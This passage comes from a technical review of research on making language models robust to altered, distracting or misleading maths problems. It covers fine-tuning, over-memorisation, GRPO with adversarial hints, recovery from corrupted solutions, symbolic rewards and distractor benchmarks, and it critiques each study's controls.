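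However, the number of consistent failures, meaning problems that Llama got wrong in the original and in every altered version, rose from 20 to 48. Zhou and colleagues inspected 20 consistent failures by hand and found that the model had sometimes repeated one mistake in every version and sometimes settled on a small set of mistakes. This would be expected if training made the model use its most common approach to each problem more often. That would remove occasional failures on problems where the approach was usually right, and occasional successes where it was usually wrong. In the terms of the first section, the model would be using its existing mechanism more reliably.

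The scores above come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama before fine-tuning by sampling five random answers per question and averaging their accuracy. It scored 88.9% on original problems and 75.7% on altered ones, slightly better than the fine-tuned model with greedy decoding. Random sampling doesn't usually improve accuracy on a single answer, and it made almost no difference to Mistral, so Llama's low greedy score before fine-tuning is odd. It may reflect a problem with how the model formatted or began its programs. Since Llama could already write correct programs for about as many of these problems as the fine-tuned model, it is doubtful that fine-tuning gave it a new method.

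### Rounding and wrong answer keys

The size of the gap is also uncertain, because some of it comes from rounding. If 30 children travel in buses that hold 8, they need 4 buses, but a program that divides correctly and doesn't round up prints 3.75. When Zhou and colleagues rounded such answers automatically, accuracy on altered versions rose to 76.0% before training and 83.1% after it. Measured against the original scores in the table, the gap is then about 7.6 points before training and 5.2 after, so training shrinks it by almost a third. Rounding accounts for roughly half of the uncorrected gap. The error counts above already include this correction, but the accuracy figures that Zhou and colleagues emphasise do not.

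Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem. About 8% of the altered GSM8K versions and 17% of the altered MATH versions have an incorrect answer, because of faulty programs, rounding mismatches or changes that no longer fit the problem. A model that solved every problem correctly would therefore still show a gap of about 8 points on GSM8K and 17 points on MATH.

Zhou and colleagues respond that removing the faulty items changes the gaps "only modestly", but this is hard to assess because they do not give the filtered scores. If the trained Llama never matched a wrong answer in the key, removing 8% of the items would raise its accuracy on altered versions from 74.6% to about 81% and reduce the gap from 13.7 points to about 7. The effect would be smaller if the model often gave the same wrong answer as the key.

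Faulty answer keys could also make a model seem to fail every altered version of a problem when it had solved them all correctly. The same program produces the answers for all the altered versions, so one bug can make every answer wrong. Such bugs can't easily explain the rise from 20 to 48, since those problems were also answered wrongly in their original form. They could explain some of the 23 problems that the trained model solved in their original form but failed in every altered version.

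Results for stronger models also cast doubt on the test. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reasoning in words, scored 97.0% on the original GSM8K problems and 73.8% on the altered versions. The model that Kutakh tested handled grade-school arithmetic reliably in words, so the questions themselves probably caused much of the 23-point loss in a model as strong as DeepSeek's.

Kutakh suggests that this reliability also explains why writing programs was the least robust method on GSM-Symbolic, since having a computer do the arithmetic then helps little and the model can still make mistakes when translating the story into code. Programs were more useful for the untrained Llama-3.1 8B. Its gap was 19.5 points when it reasoned in words and 13.2 points when it wrote programs.

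### Transfer to MATH and to reasoning in words

If fine-tuning had taught a general habit of looking past the numbers to the structure of a problem, it should also have helped on other problems, but Zhou and colleagues found no sign of this on MATH. Llama's accuracy on altered MATH versions fell from 61.6% to 59.9% with masked training and to 60.6% with concrete training. New errors rose from 139 to 141 with masked training and fell to 129 with concrete training. Some of the drop in accuracy could be the loss that ordinarily comes from training on one kind of problem, and the high share of wrong answer keys makes small changes hard to detect.

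The comparison with reasoning in words is more informative, because it keeps the GSM8K problems and changes only the form of the solution. If masked training had taught the model to understand the problems better, its results should have improved in both forms. When Llama wrote an ordinary chain of thought, masked training reduced new errors only from 611 to 584. The number of problems it solved in every altered version rose by 35, compared with 241 when it wrote programs.

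A smaller gain is expected when a model works in words, because arithmetic slips can hide an improvement. But a gain seven times smaller suggests that the training mostly improved how the model writes programs. Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and their argument for it does not depend on the size of the gap.

### Over-memorisation

Even a model whose test score stays high can become more rigid during fine-tuning. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on MetaMathQA, a set of rewritten problems based on GSM8K and MATH. They tracked accuracy together with perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a given solution:

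perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ ln *p*ₜ)

*T* is the number of pieces of text in the solution, and *p*ₜ is the probability the model gives piece *t*. If the model gave every piece a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4.

As training went on, the perplexity of the reference solutions to test problems rose, but accuracy did not fall. Ruan and colleagues call this over-memorisation. In ordinary overfitting, accuracy on new problems also falls. A maths problem has many valid solutions, so a model can reach the right answer through one it has memorised while giving very low probability to the others.

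They compared the model after 3 and 10 passes through the data. Its perplexity on GSM8K was about 4.5 times as high after 10 passes as after 3.

| Test | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K with a friendly opening sentence in the prompt | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average of six other benchmarks | 60.2% | 58.1% |

The opening sentences were harmless remarks such as "Today, we'll work through this problem together and find a clear solution." They lowered the first model's score by 1.5 points and the second's by 4 points. A developer who looked only at GSM8K would choose the second model, although it is more sensitive to irrelevant wording. The second model also produced less varied solutions, and with three or more tries per problem it was less likely than the first to find a correct answer.

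The loss on the other benchmarks is less convincing. Nearly half of it comes from a single multiple-choice science test, on which accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so both versions of the model must have had trouble with its format. Without this test, the average falls by only 1.2 points.

Ruan and colleagues recommend training for only one to four passes through the data, or averaging the weight changes from an early and a late version of the model. The averaged model scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the other benchmarks, better than either version alone. Their experiment shows that training on rewritten problems fails to prevent over-memorisation, but not that augmentation causes it, because the experiment varies the length of training and has no comparison with unaltered problems.

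### Longer training and longer solutions

Results from short training can also be misleading. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned newer base models on 20,480 maths problems with long written reasoning that included wrong turns and checks. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at maths, only a little better at other subjects, and worse at some tasks. With more training, its scores outside maths recovered and then passed their starting level. The table shows accuracy (%) on competition maths, graduate-level science and programming after eight passes.

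| Training data | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 44.1 | 37.5 |
| Maths with long reasoning | 95.1 | 63.3 | 55.1 |
| The same maths with only the final summaries | 82.4 | 48.3 | 40.3 |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5 | 53.0 | 43.8 |

The simple number game in the last row contains almost no science or programming, so the model must have gained something more general from it. Ren and colleagues suggest that it gained habits such as backtracking and checking. The base model may already have had these habits but used them too rarely. Weaker models trained on the same data wrote longer answers but gained little or got worse, which suggests that they copied only the style of the reasoning.

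These results limit what we can conclude from the experiments on programs and over-memorisation. Zhou and colleagues trained older models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for three passes on short programs, conditions that may be the least likely to produce transfer. The advice to stop after four passes also may not suit long reasoning. With the number of training steps held fixed, Qwen3-14B scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond after eight passes through 2,500 problems, but 46.8% after one pass through 20,000. Very aggressive training eventually harmed the model. But Ren and colleagues did not use altered copies, so the transfer they found came from the content of the solutions, not from augmentation.

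In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin (2025) varied both the prompts and the solutions on puzzles and arithmetic tasks. Models trained with one fixed wording of the instructions kept following the old rules when the instructions changed. Varying the instructions during training removed this shortcut and let the models follow versions they had not seen. For harder tasks, such as box-pushing puzzles on larger grids, training on written reasoning markedly improved transfer. Combining the two methods gave good results on both changed instructions and harder tasks.

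## Reinforcement learning with altered questions and misleading context

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model solutions to copy, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own. Reinforcement learning therefore avoids teaching the model someone else's wording, but it can only reinforce what the model already writes at least occasionally.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

Most of the experiments below use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with each other. If answer number *i* earns the reward *R*ᵢ, its advantage is:

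*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A limit keeps any single update from changing these probabilities much.

Suppose a model tries the pear problem with Liz's plums eight times, answering 15 twice and 19 six times. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.58.

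| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. If each answer has a 1% chance of being right, a group of 8 contains at least one right answer about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47%.

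All the text in an answer gets the same advantage. If one of the two correct answers worked out both counts and the other skipped every number that wasn't about pears, training therefore reinforces both answers equally.

### Hints that a model writes to mislead itself

The method in *Seirênes* creates altered questions during training. One model plays two roles, a reasoner that solves problems and an adversary that writes misleading hints. Each training question goes through three stages:

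1. The reasoner tries the original question eight times.
2. The adversary writes two hints that sound plausible but point towards a wrong answer.
3. The reasoner tries the question eight times under each hint. The correct answer stays the same.

The adversary's reward for a hint is the drop it causes in the reasoner's success rate. If the reasoner gets 7 of 8 attempts right without a hint and 3 of 8 with it, the reward is 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. A hint that changes nothing earns 0, and one that accidentally helps earns a negative reward. If the reasoner solves a question only once in eight attempts without a hint, no hint can earn more than 0.125. The adversary therefore earns the most on questions that the reasoner usually solves without a hint but usually gets wrong with one.

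GRPO trains the reasoner on its attempts with and without hints, in separate groups. Training drops a question once every attempt at it succeeds, including those with hints. By the end of one run, this had removed 52% of the 6,853 questions. When the researchers retested the removed questions without hints, the model solved them 98.9% of the time, compared with 95.5% for questions that a similar run had removed based only on attempts without hints. Success under misleading hints seems to be a stricter test of whether a model can solve a problem reliably.

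The hints are usually partly true. One problem asks for all triples of positive integers (*a*, *b*, *c*) for which *ab* − *c*, *bc* − *a* and *ca* − *b* are powers of 2. The hint correctly shows that *a* = *b* = *c* leads to (2, 2, 2), then suggests that this is probably the only solution, when there are 16. Under this hint, even the trained model found only 10, because its search left out the six orderings of (2, 6, 11).

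### Gains on unaltered problems and budget-matched controls

The main tests in *Seirênes* are seven sets of maths problems, mostly from competitions, and contain no hints. The table shows average accuracy (%).

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning (DAPO) | *Seirênes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.8 | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56.7 | 60.1 | 63.9 |

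DAPO is a refinement of GRPO. For Qwen3 4B, the researchers also tried another refinement, Dr.GRPO, which reached 53.7%. These are budget-matched controls, trained with the same budget but without misleading hints. Of the total gain of 10.2 points, Dr.GRPO achieved 5.9 on ordinary questions, which leaves 4.3 for the hints.

With two hints per question, the reasoner makes 24 attempts instead of 8, so a fair comparison has to account for both computing time and the number of attempts. The researchers trained three versions for 40 hours each on identical hardware: DAPO with 8 attempts per question, DAPO with 24, and the method with hints. The version with hints scored highest on the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, and was still improving when training ended. Increasing the number of attempts without hints did not produce the same gain. But the test has only 30 problems, and the researchers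 don't report how much the result varies between training runs.

Recalling old problems is also unlikely to explain the improvement. On the 2026 AIME, which took place after the release of Qwen3 4B, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 70.8%, compared with 64.9% for Dr.GRPO.

The model also improved on problems without hints, so the training must have done more than teach it to ignore them. It may have taught the model to check its own steps as critically as it checks a hint. A simpler possibility is that the hints worked partly by providing harder practice, without teaching any special skill at judging what to trust. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question it solves in all eight attempts, but if adding a hint makes three attempts fail, it can learn from that question again.

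### Fixed and evolving hints

*Seirênes* also tests whether the adversary has to keep learning. It replaces the adversary with fixed hints, written before training by either Qwen3 4B itself or Google's stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Training with either set of hints worked better than training without hints, but not as well as training with the adversary's evolving hints.

The fixed hints also became less effective. The table shows how often hints lowered the average success rate in a training step by more than 5 percentage points.

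| Source of hints | First half of training | Second half of training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from Qwen3 4B | 8.7% of steps | 3.9% of steps |
| Fixed, from Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% of steps | 1.0% of steps |
| Evolving adversary | 18.4% of steps | 20.4% of steps |

The researchers conclude that hints work best when they adapt to the model's current weaknesses. But the evolving hints were already more than twice as effective as the fixed ones in the first half, so the two sets differed in how misleading they were as well as in whether they changed. A fixed set of equally misleading hints might have produced results closer to those of the evolving set.

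### Alterations that were absent from training

Further tests apply the changed-attack idea from the work on older models, using alterations that don't come from the adversary. MATH-Perturb contains competition problems that people rewrote with either simple or hard changes. The other three sets add distractors written by Gemini 3 Flash to grade-school maths problems (GSMIR), exam questions on many academic subjects (MMLU) and elementary science questions (OpenBookQA). The last column of the table gives the best score among three other training methods, which give the model helpful hints.

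| Test for Qwen3 4B | Before training | *Seirênes* | Best method with helpful hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH-Perturb, simple | 93.9 | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| Accuracy on MATH-Perturb, hard | 73.9 | 79.1 | 76.3 |
| Drop on MMLU with distractors | 9.39 | 4.91 | 7.54 |
| Drop on OpenBookQA with distractors | 19.03 | 16.21 | 17.92 |
| Drop on GSMIR | 2.96 | 3.05 | 3.57 |

Although the model trained only on maths problems with misleading hints, distractors in MMLU questions on other subjects lowered its accuracy about half as much as they had before training. A rule fitted to the adversary's mathematical half-truths would be unlikely to transfer to those subjects.

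Nothing improved on GSMIR. This is surprising, because its added sentences are distractors like the one in the pear problem, and it is the distractor test closest to the training subject. The original drop was only about 3, so there was little to gain. It's also possible that resisting a false argument and ignoring an irrelevant fact are partly separate skills.

The robustness tests leave out DAPO and Dr.GRPO, so they have no budget-matched control. This matters most for MATH-Perturb, where a model that had only become better at maths would also score higher. Even on MMLU, one of the methods that use helpful hints reduced the drop from 9.39 to 7.54, so practice against misleading hints may not explain all of the improvement.

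### Recovering from a corrupted solution

A false step in a half-finished solution is harder for a model to dismiss than a hint, because it looks like the model's own work. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) trained models to recover from such steps. Their method, GASP, starts with competition problems that the model solves in four out of four attempts, so if the model fails after a false step is inserted, that step is probably the cause.

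The program cuts a correct solution at the start or after 25, 50 or 75% of its length. The model, acting as "polluter", rewrites about the next 10% to include a false mathematical statement, such as "10 − 1 = 8". It then returns to its ordinary role as solver and continues from the false step. A correct final answer earns the solver a reward, and a wrong one earns the polluter a reward.

At first the model almost never recovers, so even groups of 64 attempts often contain no success to reinforce. Li and colleagues therefore add a small amount of imitation. The model is given both the correct and the corrupted passage and writes a repair of one to four sentences. Training then raises the probability of this repair when the model is given only the corrupted passage.

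They argue that a model learns faster from its own repairs than from those of a stronger model. For a small update, they estimate the improvement as:

gain ≈ *c* × *p* × *Q* × ‖∇ ln *p*‖²

Here *p* is the probability that the model already gives the repair after the corrupted passage, *Q* is its chance of then finishing correctly, and *c* depends on the size of the update. The last factor measures how strongly ln *p* responds to changes in the weights. All else equal, a repair that is ten times as probable brings ten times the gain. However, the last factor is usually larger for less probable text, which would offset some of this advantage.

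The best-known results from this work are mainly for problems that the model already solves every time without corruption. On these problems, Qwen3 8B recovered in 98.7% of cases after training. Its results on the full benchmarks, shown in the table in per cent, are lower and more informative.

| Training | Recovers from a corrupted solution | Finds and explains the first error | Solves perturbed GSM8K problems |
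|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 16.2 | 53.6 |
| Corruptions without repairs | 34.4 | 28.7 | 69.9 |
| Polluter that does not learn | 40.2 | 33.0 | 79.8 |
| Repairs written by GPT-5 | 46.4 | 38.7 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5 as polluter | 83.0 | 68.5 | 89.5 |
| Full GASP | 85.7 | 72.7 | 89.8 |

GPT-5 wrote the corrupted passages for the recovery test. Under the full method, the model was trained only on its own corruptions, yet it did slightly better than the version trained on GPT-5's, so it can't have learned only to recognise its own style of error.

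The two versions with a polluter that did not learn during training also clarify the result on evolving hints. GPT-5 was a far better polluter than the untrained small model, so a model may need convincing and fresh errors, whether or not the polluter adapts to that model.

In the second column, the model marks someone else's solution, a task that GASP never trains directly. The rise from 16.2% to 72.7% suggests a broader ability to notice errors. The rise was smaller on code, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 2.9% to 16.9%. Most corruptions in training contain a false equation, so a model could learn to recalculate every equation it reads. This would help it more with marking maths solutions than with code. It would be useful in practice, but it is a narrower skill than judging whether an argument makes sense.

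The perturbed GSM8K problems differ from the originals in words, sentence structure or meaning, and contain no corrupted solution. Accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems rose from 84.9% to 93.7%, and the robustness gap shrank from about 31 points to 4. But repairs written by GPT-5 led to almost the same score on the perturbed problems, even though recovery from false steps was far worse. The ability to recover therefore can't explain most of the gain on these problems.

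None of these comparisons includes a model trained for just as long on ordinary problems. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Aravindan and Kejriwal found that small models lost 50 to 60% of their accuracy when given false equations, whereas Qwen3 8B's accuracy before training fell from 84.9% to 7.2%. GASP stopped each answer at 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) during training. If the tests used a similar limit, the untrained model may have reached it while still correcting the error, and training may partly have taught it to finish sooner.

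### Small changes in internal representations

Li and colleagues also measured how far training had moved the models' internal states. They gave each model a fixed set of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and averaged its internal states in each layer. They then reduced each average to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. The drift is the distance between the layers' average position before training and their average position after it.

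Models trained on GPT-5's repairs drifted further and lost more accuracy on TruthfulQA than models trained on their own repairs. This fits the idea that training a model on its own repairs disturbs less of what it already knows.

The measurement provides little evidence about how the model solves corrupted maths problems, because the test questions include none. It also gives only two numbers per layer, which can stay almost the same while an important computation changes. The paper's description implies that the directions are chosen separately for each version of the model. If so, a change of directions would also count as drift.

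A small maze experiment illustrates what the repairs are meant to do. A program first learned a route from one starting point to the goal, then had to reach the goal from a misleading corridor. With ordinary GRPO, it wandered for a long time and partly forgot the old route. When it was also trained to imitate its own successful returns to that route, it quickly learned a short detour and reused the rest of the route. If GASP works the same way in language models, it adds a correction step and leaves the existing solution procedure in place.

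### Rewarding the symbolic steps

In AbstRaL, Gao and colleagues train a model to solve problems with symbols in place of numbers, rewarding it for writing the right calculation in those symbols. They add no altered copies of the problems. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, first marks the numbers and replaces them with symbols. After the trained model writes its solution, a script extracts the equations and an equation solver puts the numbers back in.

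Training uses GRPO with a reward in two parts. A correct final answer earns 2.5. The symbolic steps earn up to 1.5 more, depending on how closely they match a reference solution:

symbolic reward = 1.5 × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer solution)

The edit distance is the smallest number of symbols that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one solution into the other.

In the pear problem, in0 is Nina's 6 pears and in1 is the difference of 3. The reference solution is "in0 + in1 = out0" followed by "in0 + out0 = out1", which makes 11 symbols if a separator counts as one. The doubling rule can be written as "in0 + in0 + in1 = out0". It always gives the right answer, so it receives the full 2.5 for correctness. But it is six edits away from the reference, so its symbolic reward is 1.5 × (1 − 6/11) ≈ 0.68, and its total is 3.18 instead of 4.

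This reward can therefore favour one of two procedures that give the same answer for every choice of numbers, which a reward for the final answer cannot do. However, it penalises valid solutions that differ from the reference, and it scores the steps the model writes, which may not be the steps it uses internally.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on GSM-Symbolic problems with new names and numbers, and on GSM8K problems with distractors. They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows accuracy (%) for their smallest and strongest models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B.

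| Version | 0.5B, new names and numbers | 0.5B, distractors | 7B, new names and numbers | 7B, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with eight examples | 34.0 | 22.7 | 87.7 | 76.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions | 32.3 | 15.2 | 88.1 | 81.5 |
| Full AbstRaL | 44.6 | 36.5 | 90.2 | 82.3 |
| Without outside tools | 43.6 | 35.6 | 90.0 | 81.8 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 29.6 | 28.3 | 78.5 | 74.5 |
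| Without the symbolic reward | 37.6 | 31.3 | 83.2 | 78.1 |
| Without planning and quoted conditions | 42.6 | 23.6 | 88.1 | 66.8 |

"Without outside tools" means that the trained model itself did the work of the 70B model, the script and the equation solver. Accuracy fell by at most about a point, so the tools contribute little at test time. Reinforcement learning contributes much more, since the models lost 8 to 15 points without it. The model still worked through the same separate stages without the tools, so the test without tools doesn't show how well it would do if it simply read a problem and answered it.

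The 70B model also rewrote the training solutions into symbolic form. Gao and colleagues argue that this changed only the format of the solutions, and they report roughly the same results when an 8B model did the rewriting. That makes it less likely that the trained models merely picked up the skill of a much larger model.

The last row of the table suggests that the robustness to distractors comes from the format of the solutions. In the full method, each solution first lists smaller questions and then quotes the facts that each one needs. Without this format, the 7B model's accuracy fell by 15.5 points on problems with distractors but by only 2.1 points on problems with new names and numbers. *DAGGER*, whose models label distractors as they write out a calculation, reported a similar result.

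The stronger model's smaller robustness gap is partly misleading. Its gap on problems with distractors was 6.9 points with AbstRaL, compared with 11.9 points with reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions. Of that 5-point reduction, 4.2 points came from lower accuracy on the original problems (89.2% instead of 93.4%) and 0.8 from higher accuracy on the altered ones. The 0.5B model improved on both the original and the altered problems.

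Transfer to other subjects was uneven. The 7B model's accuracy on BBH, a collection of difficult and varied reasoning tasks, rose from 43.7% to 54.8%, but its scores on MATH and most academic subjects barely changed.

### Swapping the unknown with a given number

*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction of the calculation in a problem, whereas changing the numbers keeps it the same. The method hides one of the given numbers, states the original answer as a fact and asks for the hidden number. The pear problem becomes: "Nina picks 6 pears. Omar picks more pears than Nina. Together they pick 15. How many more does Omar pick?" The answer is 3.

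Gemini 3 Flash writes the reversed problem in natural language, then solves it to check that the problem has only one answer and doesn't reveal it. The hidden number is the answer key, so nobody has to work out a new one.

The doubling rule fails on the reversed pear problem, since it gives 2 × 6 + 15 = 27. But the sound procedure for the original problem also fails if a model applies it unchanged, because the reversed problem requires a different calculation. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model solved the original by a shortcut.

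Zhao and colleagues tested 20 models on six benchmarks and found that reversing problems made some harder and others easier. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 52.1% to 41.4% on GSM8K, while Gemma 3 27B rose from 16.4% to 43.6% on the 2025 AIME. Models sometimes answered a reversed problem with the original problem's answer, which could indicate memorisation. The rate was 2.9% on MATH problems and 0.4% on the 2025 AIME. However, the text of every reversed problem contains the original answer, so a model could copy it without having seen the original problem.

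One experiment tested reversed problems as training data. It used 1,000 GSM8K problems to make two training sets, one that added a reversed version of each problem and one that repeated each problem. Both sets had 2,000 items, so the comparison controls for quantity. The experiment used GRPO to train four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on each set. The table shows each model's accuracy (%) after training on each set, with results for the repeated problems listed first.

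| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AgentCoMa (maths with common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.7 → 50.1 | 30.1 → 31.4 | 11.5 → 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 → 51.8 | 32.8 → 30.9 | 14.9 → 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.7 → 29.5 | 13.0 → 15.0 | 16.2 → 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.2 → 67.2 | 46.2 → 48.5 | 21.5 → 21.9 |

The researchers count 17 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark in which reversed problems did better. Eight of the 24 comparisons are on AIME problems, where every score was below 4% and the largest gain, 2.2 points, is less than one extra problem. For each benchmark, the researchers also chose the version of each model that scored highest on it. This helped both training sets, but it makes small differences less trustworthy.

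Because the control repeated old problems instead of adding new ones, it can't rule out that 1,000 new problems of the ordinary kind would have helped just as much as the reversed ones. Zhao and colleagues also tested the trained models only on ordinary problems, so their results can't show whether the models became better at reasoning from an answer back to a missing number, which is the skill the training was supposed to teach.

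### Changes that would produce the same transfer

The best evidence that models learn more than a narrow shortcut comes from tests that differ greatly from the training tasks. Training with misleading hints in maths problems made distractors in other subjects less harmful, and training to continue corrupted solutions made a model better at marking solutions written by others. A shortcut based on the wording or position of the training alterations would not explain either result.

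At least three broader changes could explain them:

- The model checks claims against the problem before it uses them.
- The model gives less weight to any text other than the question itself.
- The model makes fewer mistakes in general, so a distraction is less likely to tip it into a wrong answer.

Testing the models with correct hints would help to separate these possibilities. A model that checks claims should benefit from a correct hint and resist a false one, whereas a model that discounts added text should be little affected by either. Neither *Seirênes* nor Li and colleagues report such a test for their trained models. The insurer in the first section would care about the difference, because some of the added information in a letter is important.

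A budget-matched control would show how much of the improvement comes from making fewer mistakes in general. *Seirênes* includes one for unaltered problems but not for altered ones, and GASP has none. Written corrections can't settle the question because they may not reflect how the model finds the answer.

The choice of training problems supports the view that these methods make existing abilities more reliable. GASP uses only problems that the model already solves every time, and the adversary in *Seirênes* receives the most reward on problems that the model usually solves. The model therefore practises reaching answers it could already find, but under harder conditions. It may still learn something new, such as when to distrust what it reads, but correct answers on unfamiliar alterations would not distinguish a new ability from an improvement in an existing one.

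## Synthetic problems whose correct solution path is known

A program that generates a problem can also record which quantities a correct solution must use. Researchers can then score a model's written solution path as well as its final answer. The doubling rule from the first section would fail this test because it reaches 15 without working out Omar's count. The program can also produce any number of new problems and vary one feature at a time, such as the number of distractors or steps.

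### A small graph solved by hand

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built GSM-DC, a benchmark of generated word problems with distractors. Each problem has a dependency graph whose nodes are quantities, with an arrow from A to B if calculating B requires A. In one example about shops, the solver must find M. The letters here replace long names such as "Science Park's Zion Market".

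| Quantity | What the problem states | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3 | Yes |
| Z | 1 more than T | Yes |
| M | 4 times Z | Yes |
| E | 4 | No |
| S | The sum of Z, T and M | No |

Working backwards from the question gives the solution path. M depends on Z, Z depends on T, and the problem gives T. The values are then T = 3, Z = 3 + 1 = 4 and M = 4 × 4 = 16. GSM-DC keeps numbers small by using only the remainder after division by 5, so the answer is 1.

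E and S are distractors. E has no link to the other quantities, but S is harder to dismiss because it depends on all three quantities on the solution path. The generator fixes this path before adding distractors. Arrows may run from the path to a distractor but never back, so a distractor can't affect the answer. This avoids the dispute over GSM-Symbolic, where some of the added clauses arguably affected the answer.

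Path accuracy counts a written solution as correct when it includes every dependency on the path and no unneeded quantity, even if the arithmetic is wrong. Step accuracy also requires correct arithmetic. One mistake anywhere in the solution gives that problem a score of zero.

| Written solution | Final answer | Path | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 3, Z = T + 1 = 4, M = 4 × Z = 1 | Right | Right | Right |
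| T = 3, Z = T + 1 = 4, M = 4 × Z = 2 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| E = 4, M = 4 × E = 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The last solution uses the wrong quantity, which happens to have the same value as Z. Such coincidences are common with only five possible values, and a pure guess is right one time in five. A correct final answer alone is therefore weak evidence of correct reasoning on this benchmark.

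Yang and colleagues first tested existing models, giving each five worked examples. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. These models are old, and their low scores with a single distractor may be partly due to the unusual arithmetic and the rigid solution format.

The researchers also report that the error rate grows roughly as *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors. For Grok, they put δ at 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. But Grok's two scores correspond to a rise in error from 57% to 81%, which gives a δ of only about 0.13, so the formula is at best a rough description.

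### Training with and without distractors

Next, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on 30,000 problems with 2 to 15 steps. They compared training on problems without distractors, problems with distractors, and both. They then tested the models on 300 new problems with distractors for each length up to 22 steps. The table shows path accuracy (%).

| Steps in the test problem | Trained without distractors | Trained on both | Trained with distractors |
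|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 15 | 41.3 | 71.2 | 74.7 |
| 16 | 22.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| 17 | 21.0 | 23.0 | 21.3 |
| 18 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| 22 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

On problems no longer than those used in training, distractor training raised path accuracy by 33 points. The gain fell to 11 points at 16 steps, was never more than 4 points on longer problems, and disappeared by about 20 steps. With 300 problems per length, a difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

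In GSM-DC, training on a mix of problems with and without distractors worked almost as well as training on distractor problems alone, whereas mixing gave only a small gain in the experiment by Anantheswaran and colleagues. This may be because GSM-DC's solutions never mention the distractors, so both kinds of problem have solutions in the same form.

### Selecting facts and following long chains

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of distractors in the training problems. The table shows step accuracy (%) on problems within the trained length and on longer ones.

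| Distractors in training | 2 to 15 steps, no distractors | 2 to 15 steps, distractors | 16 to 22 steps, no distractors | 16 to 22 steps, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Hard | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixture of all three | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

The model trained without distractors could solve most short problems, but adding distractors cut its accuracy by more than half. Its training problems contained no unneeded sentences, so the rule "use every sentence" would have worked on all of them. Training on hard distractors shrank the robustness gap from 46 points to about 4. Accuracy on distractor-free problems did not change, so the model had become better at selecting the relevant facts but no better at using them to solve the problem.

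Training on the mixture also improved arithmetic on distractor problems. About 13% of the correct paths contained a wrong calculation when the model had trained without distractors, compared with 2% when it had trained on the mixture. Distractors therefore seem to disrupt calculation even when a model leaves them out of its written solution.

On long problems, distractors lowered the score of the model trained without them by only 4 points, so even perfect selection of facts could have raised it by little more than that. The small gain on these problems is therefore weak evidence that the new skill at selecting facts failed to carry over to them. GSM-DC limits the overall size of each graph, which leaves little room for distractors in long problems. A hard problem with two steps has at least five distractors, but one with 16 steps may have only two. Light problems with 11 or more steps have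 none.

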